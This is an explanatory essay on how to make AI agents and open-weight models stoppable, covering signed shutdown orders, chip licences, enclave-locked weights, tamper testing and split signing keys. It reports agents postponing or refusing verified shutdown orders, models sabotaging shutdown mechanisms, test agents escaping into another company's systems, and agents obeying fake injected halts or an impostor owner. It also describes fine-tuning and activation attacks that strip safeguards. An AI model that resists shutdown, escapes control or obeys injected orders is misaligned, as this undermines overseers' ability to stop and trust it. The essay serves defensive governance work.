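1. The researchers take a record of an agent working on a programming task and cut it off at some point.
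2. They add a shutdown request as the next thing the agent reads. There are six versions, including a plain request to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, and a warning that the budget is nearly used up.
3. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a signature check. If it asks, a separate program checks the signature and reports the result.
4. The agent then makes its decision.

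The signature covers the text of the shutdown request, the task it applies to and the time of issue. The agent gets a fingerprint of the public key in advance, while the private key and the checking program stay outside its reach. Checking is optional, so an agent that stops immediately without checking the signature counts as compliant.

Seven models took 63,000 of these tests, which were built from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' recorded sessions. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests.

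The researchers had also run the two benchmarks without signatures, so the request was only text. In another experiment, also without signatures, they hid a fake emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during its task, and stopping counted as an error. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signatures | Fake orders obeyed, out of 32 |
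|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, the models that ignored genuine orders most often also tended to ignore fake ones, while Gemini, which nearly always obeyed genuine orders, also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones. An agent that can't check whether an order is genuine has to either ignore some genuine orders or obey some fake ones. Adding a signature check made every model except DeepSeek more obedient on Terminal-Bench, some of them much more so.

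The experiment doesn't show that the check would also have protected Gemini from the fakes. Every completed check on the two benchmarks found a valid signature, so the agents never encountered a bad one there. They could also stop without checking, and a gullible agent may do so.

Some agents confirmed that an order was genuine and still kept working. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. When told that the budget was nearly gone, it wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly. These failures reflect diligence more than defiance, but the agent still keeps running. If 10,000 agents were running and each had a 1.4% chance of ignoring the order, about 140 would continue.

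Biyani and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect an agent that prevents the order from being sent. They blocked the agents' commands during the tests, so an agent that chose to stop only stated that choice, and no running process ended.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

In those tests, a program outside the agent verified the order and then let the agent decide whether to obey it. Perez argues that the agent shouldn't have that choice, and that a shutdown has to rely on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around. He cites experiments in which some models, explicitly told to allow a shutdown, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish their task. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, where it should carry more weight, made most models more likely to resist.

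He interprets these results cautiously because the scenarios are artificial, the models often suspect a test, and the rate of resisting shutdown was only about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic situations. But his conclusion doesn't depend on resistance being common. A model weighs even a firm instruction against other considerations, and whether it stops shouldn't depend on the outcome.

An operator who wants to stop an agent can do so fairly easily through the software around the model. To send an email, for example, the model only produces text requesting it, and an ordinary program has to send it. Someone who controls that program can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model writes.

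Perez is equally worried about agents that obey too easily. In one case he describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. An attacker can therefore exploit a stop command that nobody authenticates. He wants three things to work independently of the agent: the signature check, the check that the sender has authority over this particular system, and the mechanism that carries out the stop.

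This solves the problem of an unreliable agent, but an open-weight model also has an owner who may not want it to stop. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. On a hosted system, several companies usually divide these between them. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own machines controls the first four, or at least their own end of them.

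The services his agent connects to can still refuse to deal with it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. Such defences protect the service that has them, but the owner of a hostile copy can point it at another target.

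Stopping the copy itself then comes down to the chips or the electricity.

### Chips that need permission to run

If a chip shuts down only when it receives a signed order, its owner can block the order by disconnecting the chip from the internet or shielding it from radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore proposes a chip that runs only while it has recent permission, which the authority can decline to renew. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly calls an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately decides what information reaches the device.

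The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block does some simple job that the chip can't work without, such as directing data to the left or the right. It also keeps a count, called the usage allowance, of how many more times it may do that job. Each block goes through the following cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it out. The chip's owner passes it to the authority.
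3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the allowance goes up by a fixed amount.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The nonce prevents replays because each licence is valid only for the number it was issued for. The date in a signed shutdown order is meant to do something similar, but it relies on a clock the owner can change. The security block counts operations instead of hours, so it doesn't need a clock.

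Suppose a very slow block performs 1,000 operations a second, and a licence allows 86.4 million operations, or one day's work. On Monday evening the authority learns that the owner is using the chip to run a dangerous model, and decides not to renew the licence.

| Time | What happens | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The owner turns the chip on, and the block sends out the nonce 4817 | 0 |
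| Monday, 9:01 | A signed licence for 4817 arrives and passes the check | 86.4 million |
| Monday, 21:01 | The chip has run at full speed for 12 hours | 43.2 million |
| Tuesday, 9:01 | The block has sent out a new nonce, 2950, but no licence has come back, so it stops | 0 |
| Tuesday, 9:05 | The owner enters Monday's licence again, and the block rejects it because it is for 4817 | 0 |
| Tuesday, 9:10 | The owner restarts the chip, which gives him a zero allowance and another new nonce | 0 |

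If the owner had run the chip at half speed, Monday's licence would have lasted until Wednesday morning. He can spread out the computation he has left, but he can't get more of it. (A real nonce has 128 bits, so the same one will practically never come up twice.)

### When silence stops the machine

If a shutdown order gets lost, the network goes down or the owner blocks the message, the copy keeps running. If the copy instead needs a regularly renewed licence to run, any of these failures stops it. A regulator wants this when an owner is uncooperative, but a broken connection can also halt a hospital's computers.

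*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes making licences last long enough, perhaps several days, for someone to repair the connection or deliver the licences on a storage device. But longer licences delay shutdown. An agent breaking into a company's network could do all its damage before a three-day licence ran out.

The authority must also keep signing licences for as long as the chips are in use. To estimate how often nonces might repeat, the paper assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, every block using two licences a day, which requires two billion signatures daily, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can manage that, but everyone with such a chip would depend on the signing never being interrupted. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would stop for good, so the paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Anyone who stole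 the key could issue themselves unlimited licences. The paper suggests limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a less drastic proposal described by the research organisation RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. The proposal resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them.

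Chip licences are also a poor fit for released models because the embedded switch is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of calculations so that nobody could carry out a very large training run without permission. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so a few unlocked or older chips would be enough to run one.

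Withholding a licence also stops whatever else the owner is running on the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions licences that would permit only particular model weights, but leaves them to future work.

### Weights that work only in secure hardware

Another approach is to lock the model instead of the chip. The developer scrambles the weights before releasing them, so they are useless without the information needed to unscramble them. The developer puts that information in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

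A sealed area is usually too small and slow to run a whole model. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes a way of doing most of the computation on an ordinary GPU. The method is designed to prevent theft of image-recognition networks that a company installs on its customers' devices.

A single weight is enough to show how it works. Suppose the true weight is 5, so an input of 10 should give 50. The developer splits the 5 into 2 + 0.5 × 6, publishes the numbers 2 and 6 along with a decoy, 4, and keeps the 0.5 in the sealed area. When an input of 10 arrives:

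1. The sealed area hides it by adding a random number, say 3, and sends 13 to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies 13 by each of the published numbers and returns 26, 78 and 52.
3. The sealed area ignores the 52, which came from the decoy, and calculates 26 + 0.5 × 78 = 65.
4. It subtracts the effect of the added 3, which is 5 × 3 = 15, and gets 50.

The owner can watch the GPU, but the GPU never receives the real input or the real weight. The actual method does this with whole filters (small grids of weights that slide across an image) and also shuffles their order.

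Disguising only a few weights doesn't work well. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that disguised just 0.002% of a network's weights. The altered weights can stand out from the smooth pattern that trained weights usually form, so an attacker can find them and retrain only those. Disguising all the weights is safer but slower. According to their abstract, the new method cuts the extra running time by 16% compared with similarly secure schemes, but the figure is followed by a leftover drafting note to replace it with the concrete value, so it is best ignored.

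Even if the owner can't break the scrambling, they can ask the model many questions and train an imitation on its answers. The researchers also assume that the sealed area is perfectly secure. They designed the method for image networks, so it is not evidence that a large language model would run fast enough this way.

With some changes, this could become a shutdown control. The sealed area could require a new licence each day before doing its part of the calculation. If the developer stopped issuing licences, the model would stop but the chip could still do other work, which isn't possible with an ordinary chip licence. Zheng and colleagues don't propose this, but they do intend only users authorised by the developer to have the key.

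A model released like this would be open in name only. People could download the file, but they would need particular hardware and the developer's continuing permission to run it. They couldn't read the real weights, and they probably couldn't fine-tune them, for example to adapt the model to a hospital's own scans. Researchers couldn't examine how it works. For many users it would be much like a hosted model that runs in their own building, with the advantage that their data stays there.

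It would also be more fragile than a chip licence. Defeating the switch on one chip unlocks only that chip, but someone who extracts the true weights from one sealed area can post them online, and then anyone can run an ordinary copy on any hardware, with no licence to expire.

### Old chips, broken chips and reluctant makers

Hardware controls work only on chips built with them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace those already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this delay a central unresolved constraint and describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Every model published in the meantime will run on chips that don't require authorization.

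Changing the chips' firmware would be quicker. The designer of the embedded switch earlier proposed a version that relies on security features in existing chips, but warns that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the same trade-off between firmware that could arrive soon and sturdier hardware that would take longer. An owner who wanted to keep a copy running would also have a reason not to install the update.

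For existing chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes unplugging them as a fallback. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was off by measuring its power use, or check individual servers with cameras. Cutting the power to a whole building also stops any unrelated work there, so the authors recommend keeping AI chips separate from other computers. This could work for a large site with a known location and a cooperative operator or government, but it is not much use against a copy running on a few machines in an office.

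The embedded switch handles physical attack better than it handles the other objections. The chip's owner has physical access to it and can try to disrupt its circuits with voltage changes or lasers, or to rewire them with an ion beam. But the owner would have to disable most of several thousand separate blocks without damaging the calculations they control, whereas an attacker usually needs only one success. Modern AI chips also have features too small for the most common ion-beam tools to resolve. And because the chip holds only a public key, it contains no secret worth extracting, unlike the sealed area that protects scrambled weights.

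This protection would take up little space on a chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

These are arguments about a design, though, and nobody has yet attacked a finished chip. The paper mainly has in mind a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious target. A flaw in the signature scheme would also be serious, because nobody can change a key that is wired into the circuit. For this reason, the design mixes blocks that use different kinds of cryptography, and even includes some that compare long lists of secret bits and use no cryptography at all. (Those blocks would have secrets to protect.)

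The leading chip makers would have to agree to do substantial work on the design, and they have reasons to hesitate. A faulty block could shut down a paying customer's chip. Each round of licensing also sends roughly 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip, which may alarm customers who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet to stop data getting out.

The best evidence of how chipmakers might respond comes from a dispute over a milder requirement, that chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks to prevent smuggling to China. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports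 the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that by December 2026 Nvidia was requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its verification software, and planned to send inspectors to check the chips in person. The company evidently can impose conditions on customers after a sale when it has a reason to. But this software is for finding missing chips, and a customer who accepts that may still refuse to buy a chip that somebody else can turn off.

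## Testing whether the control holds

A developer has to find out whether a keyed control works before releasing the model, because she can't repair the control in copies others have downloaded. The usual safety tests send a model prompts and score its answers. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that these tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, since someone who alters its weights may make it behave much worse. They recommend tampering with the weights during testing to provide a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings for several times the load they expect.

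Few developers report doing this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found tampering tests in only one, for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. (Some developers may run tests without reporting them.)

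Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, provide a good model for such a test. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways to see whether the models would still refuse harmful requests. A designer could test a keyed control with the same procedure:

1. Fix what the attacker can spend.
2. Choose the kinds of tampering.
3. Search for the settings that make each attack work best.
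4. Discard any attacked model that is no longer useful.
5. Report the worst result that remains.

### Fixing the budget

How well a defence appears to work can depend on the strength of the attack. Hossain's team tested Booster, a defence that weakens the effect of each step of harmful training. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned version of Booster cut the attacked Qwen3-8B model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a full-strength attack, no version of Booster kept any model's score below 0.82.

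Researchers often express the budget in training steps, but steps differ in size and some attacks don't involve training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware and applies to every kind of attack. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it processes, and about six when it trains on that token. For a model with 8 billion weights, training on a million tokens takes about 48,000 trillion operations, the same as running the model on three million tokens. A tester can therefore compare an attack that trains the model with one that tries thousands of prompts.

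The number of operations doesn't measure skill or the difficulty of finding data, so the tester also has to say who the attacker is. Tse and colleagues describe four levels: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Testing only the first two would be a mistake, because a professional team can remove the control and post the altered model for everyone else.

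### Searching for the worst case

Two of the nine kinds of tampering in TamperBench represent accidents, in which a user fine-tunes the model on harmless text. Three others use fine-tuning on harmful examples, one of them with examples in another language. Another three combine harmful examples with the kind of framing people use to talk models out of refusing. The last alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing the weights.

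Each attack has settings, such as the learning rate, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong. Hossain's team ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, using a program that chose new settings based on earlier results. This came to 6,720 trials across eight such attacks and 21 models. They tried only one group of settings for the attack on the model's internal numbers, because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as fine-tuning. That attack seemed fairly mild on the larger models they tested, but searching for better settings might have made it stronger.

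The researchers scored the attacked models with StrongREJECT, on which answers score higher if they comply with a harmful request and are specific and convincing. They also gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, and discarded any trial in which the model's score on them fell by more than 10% of its starting value. A model that started at 50% had to stay at 45% or above.

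Without this limit, a search for the most harmful model can select one that is too damaged to help anyone. In one search, the selected version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests, but its advice would probably have been poor.

The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary. An attacker who wants help with one subject might accept a larger loss in the others, and harmfulness rose further when the researchers allowed a 20% drop. Some trials also probably passed or failed by chance, because a score of 45% on 560 questions has a margin of error of about four points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point drop the limit allows.

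The last step is to report the worst surviving result instead of an average, because averaging hid two successful attacks among 28 in TAR's early tests. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* distinguishes a guarantee against one attack from a guarantee against a whole family of attacks. If the three attacks in a family need 500, 200 and 40 training steps to succeed, the model resists that family for 40 steps, although the average is 247. The paper counts only training steps, and notes that a tester who wants to report the full effort must add any work done on the weights beforehand.

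### How the models did

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack usually combined harmful examples with a persuasive framing, but plain harmful fine-tuning did almost as well. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller experiment with 30 trials per attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

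A low score can also mean that a model is not very capable. After deliberate attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smallest model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. Testers should therefore report refusals and answer quality separately.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. TAR, which rehearses attacks during training, lowered the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. After deliberate attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get about 10% and the undefended model got about 45%. The score was low partly because the model often failed to give its answer as a letter, but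 it still scored only 24% when another model graded its answers by their meaning.

The usefulness limit didn't account for this damage because it was set relative to each model's performance just before the attack. An attacked TAR model passed if it stayed above about 16%. A tester should also compare the protected model with the original to measure how much the protection itself reduces usefulness.

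CRL trains a model to represent harmful prompts in similar ways so that it can't answer them in detail. The model kept its general abilities, but CRL gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks, with a worst-case score of 0.87. It did help against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which the average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After deliberate attacks, the other three defended versions refused about as rarely as the undefended model.

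Hossain's team also applied each of seven published defences to three models, mostly with the settings their designers recommended. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

TamperBench measures a model only after an attack has finished, so it can't show how long a defence lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead test models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they calculate

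**score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)**

and then average the scores over the attack. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average on three general tests. Suppose two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when the defence fails. If one fails at step 400 and the other at step 50, they score 0.37 and 0.20, although they end up in the same state.

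TAR came last of eleven models with a score of 0.145, while an undefended Llama model scored 0.316. TAR's safety averaged 0.917, but its capability averaged 0.144, which is worse than guessing and suggests it was again failing to answer in the required form.

However, multiplying the two numbers gives a more capable model a better score even after the safeguard has gone, when greater capability makes the model more dangerous. SEAM is designed to collapse under harmful training, and would lose points for doing so. TamperBench handles this more sensibly by treating a ruined model as a failed attack.

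### Attacks that need no training

Eight of TamperBench's nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning, and most tamper-resistant training also prepares a model to resist fine-tuning. But someone who runs their own copy of a model may be able to tamper with it without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests two kinds of tampering that take less compute than fine-tuning: manipulating the text that the model works from, and changing its internal activity to suppress refusals.

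The three models in that study were a small model that its developers had made safer during its original training, a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. These attacks substantially increased harmful responses, even in models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues likewise found that changes made without gradients can defeat defences built against fine-tuning.

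A self-destructing model collapses only when someone trains it, and SpecDef also disrupts only training, so neither defence stops attacks that don't involve training. A test limited to fine-tuning therefore covers only the kind of attack these defences resist best.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing prompts, internal activity and weights before release. For a shutdown control, a prompt-level test could simply give the model standing instructions to ignore shutdown orders. Such instructions sharply reduced the effect of AutoGuard's stopping text on web agents.

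Casper and colleagues list further kinds of tampering that researchers have mostly neglected when testing defences, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging a model with another one, and distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers). Nobody can test every combination, and Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows which tests are redundant. It seems sensible to start with the cheapest attacks. A real attacker would probably do the same, and if one of them works, the developer doesn't need to pay for a large training run to learn that the control fails.

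### Testing the key

A keyed control that withstands every attempt to remove it is still useless if it responds to the wrong input or doesn't respond to the right one. The developer needs to test four kinds of input.

| Input | Shutdown control | Refusal control | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | Stops | Answers | The key holder can't use the control |
| Wrong key | Keeps running | Refuses | Outsiders can operate it by guessing |
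| No key | Keeps running | Refuses | It misfires or leaks in ordinary use |
| Near-miss key | Keeps running | Refuses | It accepts more than the real key |

Here, a wrong key is a random key of the right length, and a near miss is a key that differs slightly from the real one. Testing with random keys would probably never have revealed that "EtherealMind" opened a model locked with "SylphicMind". For a signed shutdown order, near misses should include genuine orders with a changed date or scope, orders for another model, and exact copies of expired orders.

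The developer should repeat all four tests after ordinary fine-tuning and after compression, since users routinely do both. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, but it can also include pruning. There is a precedent for retesting: Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR models on economics and then checked the safeguard again. Such changes may remove a trigger or make it less precise, so that it starts responding to other inputs.

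The changes should also be tested together, because a user may fine-tune a model and then compress it. Casper and colleagues note that no standard tests exist for realistic sequences of changes, even for watermarks. Running four inputs on the original model, a fine-tuned copy, a compressed copy and a copy with both changes gives 16 tests.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 wrong keys and it never shuts down. The true rate of false shutdowns may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false shutdowns is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

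**(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%**

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n clean trials is about 3/n. A limit of 0.1% would allow up to 10,000 false shutdowns over 10 million requests with wrong keys. To reduce the limit to one in 10 million, the tester would need about 30 million clean trials. If she saw one false shutdown in her 3,000 trials, the limit would rise to about 0.16%, or 16,000 false shutdowns over the same 10 million requests.

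In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) reason similarly about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They found none that worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated the least that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend to find one, and didn't conclude that none exists.

Most real requests contain no key, so the developer needs a separate, much stricter limit for those. If she wants to be 95% confident in all 16 tests at once and keep each limit at 0.1%, a standard correction raises the number of clean trials she needs per test from about 3,000 to about 5,800.

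These limits apply only to inputs like the ones in the test, so they don't cover someone who searches for a string that fools the model. With a signature checker, the cryptography protects against that search and the tests mainly find programming mistakes, but a trained trigger has no comparable security proof.

Sending 3,000 prompts to one fine-tuned copy still tests only one round of fine-tuning. If the developer fine-tunes 20 copies in different ways and the shutdown trigger survives in all of them, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 14% on the share of fine-tuned copies that lose it. If users make 10,000 such copies, as many as 1,400 might ignore a genuine shutdown order. This limit matters more to a regulator than the result for the original model, but lowering it is expensive because each additional trial requires another training run.

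### What to publish with the weights

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues recommend publishing detailed documentation and evaluation data with a model's weights. They also say that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states, since that is what an attacker will have. For the invented model Heron 2, the part of the release report about its shutdown control might look like this:

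| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | A skilled developer with one machine for a week |
| Kinds of tampering | Prompts, internal activity, fine-tuning and quantization, but not merging or distillation |
| Search | 40 trials for each kind of attack |
| Cost of the control | One point on MMLU-Pro, compared with the same model without it |
| Worst case | Fine-tuning removed the shutdown response in four hours for $90, with a 3% loss on MMLU-Pro |
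| Wrong keys | No false shutdowns in 3,000 trials, so at most 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The trigger survived in 20 of 20 copies, so up to 14% of such copies may lose it |
| Outside check | An independent auditor with full access repeated the worst attack |
| Remaining risk | The control may help with cooperative owners, but will not stop a skilled one |

The public version can describe the successful attack by its type and the resources it required, while the auditor gets the full procedure. A list of what the developer did not test is just as important, because readers may otherwise assume the control passed those tests too.

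Tse and colleagues say that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should say so when they report them. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any significant change to the training data, the later training methods, the model's design, its ability to use tools, or the way it is released. For a keyed control, a new public key or a new format for orders should also prompt retesting.

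The results should affect whether the developer releases the weights. Under the framework, a developer can fully release a model in the green zone, should restrict or gradually roll out one in the yellow zone, and should suspend the release of one in the red zone. A green model must pose an acceptable risk even after someone has removed its safeguards, so a shutdown control that an attacker can remove for $90 can't justify moving a model from yellow to green.

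A gradual release gives the developer a chance to fix a control while it can still change every copy of the model. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the research organisation Concordia AI, took this approach with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A year earlier, its technical report on GLM-4.5 was one of the nine in which Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests.

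## Who holds the keys

A signature checker accepts any order signed with the private key, whether the signer is the rightful holder, a thief or an official under political pressure. A control that passed every technical test could still do great harm if the wrong person had the key, or be useless if the right person had lost it.

### Four possible holders

Holding the key and deciding when to use it can be separate jobs. A court could order a shutdown, for example, and leave the developer to sign it. This is a rough comparison of the candidates for holding the key:

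| Key holder | Speed | Abuse | Coercion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes, if someone is on call | May delay a shutdown that costs it money, or halt a rival's copies | Its home government can order it to sign | May go bankrupt or change owners |
| Government agency | Hours or days | May halt the copies of critics or foreigners | Political leaders can put pressure on officials | Will probably outlast the developer |
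| Court | Usually days | Has to hear arguments and give reasons | Depends on how independent the judges are | Has little experience of guarding keys |
| Several holders jointly | As slow as the last holder they need | Several would have to collude | Someone would have to pressure several | Can survive losing some keys |

The developer can act fastest and knows the model best, but it has a conflict of interest, since stopping a popular model would anger its customers. A government has less reason to protect sales, but a hospital in Brazil might reasonably avoid a model that an American agency could shut down, or remove the control as a precaution. Owners of released models can often remove a control with little effort, so it will last mainly where they trust the key holder.

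The key holder also has to keep out thieves, possibly including foreign intelligence services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI company could protect its model weights and other secrets against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard calls for two people to authorise critical operations involving the most sensitive models, and for a two-person rule in the most secure areas. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft is part of an effort to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029, so a key holder can't simply buy it today.

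One of the main ways AI developers protect model weights is by limiting how fast data can leave the area that holds them, because a large model takes a long time to copy. This would do little to protect a private signing key, which can fit on a slip of paper. Keys are usually protected by a device that signs messages without ever revealing the key, but a thief who gets access to the device can still have it sign something.

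### Splitting the key

A threshold scheme divides a key among several people so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes one way to do this.

Suppose a developer wants any three of five people to be able to recover the toy private key from earlier, which was 7. She picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and uses them to write the formula 7 + 2x + x². She then gives each person the result for a different value of x:

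| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

The formula describes a curve, and the key is the curve's height at x = 0. Three points determine a curve of this kind. If the first three holders meet, they can calculate (3 × 10) − (3 × 15) + 22 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can't, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both of their points. (Real schemes work with remainders, as RSA does, so that the size of a share gives no hint about the key.)

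In this version, the holders have to combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the whole key. With threshold signing, each holder instead uses her share to produce part of a signature, without revealing the share. In the simplest case, two holders have shares of 3 and 4, which add up to the key, 7. To sign the order 4, the first calculates 4³ = 64 and the second calculates 4⁴ = 256. Multiplying the two gives 16,384, and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the same signature as before.

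How many holders should have to agree depends on whether misuse or failure would be worse. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of stealing each share, each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, and these events are independent.

| Holders needed | Chance that thieves can misuse the switch | Chance that the switch fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
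| Any 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The 0.12% for three out of five is the chance that thieves get at least three shares. The chance that they get exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%, since there are ten ways to choose three people out of five, and the chances of getting four or five add very little. Requiring three of five makes misuse about 40 times less likely than with one holder, and failure about 12 times less likely. Requiring all five would be a mistake for an emergency switch, because the switch would fail two times in five.

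These figures are probably too optimistic because the events are unlikely to be independent. All five holders might use the same brand of signing device, and a flaw in it would expose every share. A 1% chance of such a flaw would raise the total risk of misuse from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A network failure could make several holders unreachable at once. If all five live in the same country, its government can compel them all with one law.

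A designer can reduce these risks by choosing holders in different countries who use different equipment. But such holders may take longer to reach, and they may disagree about whether a model is dangerous enough to stop. Requiring three of the five holders is also too cumbersome for routinely lifting a refusal for vetted laboratories, so the five could authorise a smaller office to issue those keys for a limited time.

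### The Clipper chip

The US government tried a built-in control with a split key in the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls while allowing investigators with legal authority to listen. Each chip had its own key, which the government divided into two parts that worked only together. It gave one part to the standards agency NIST and the other to an office in the Treasury.

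With each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. An investigator who obtained both parts of the chip's key could recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation. To stop people from omitting the block or replacing it with nonsense, the receiving chip checked a 16-bit checksum and would not decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

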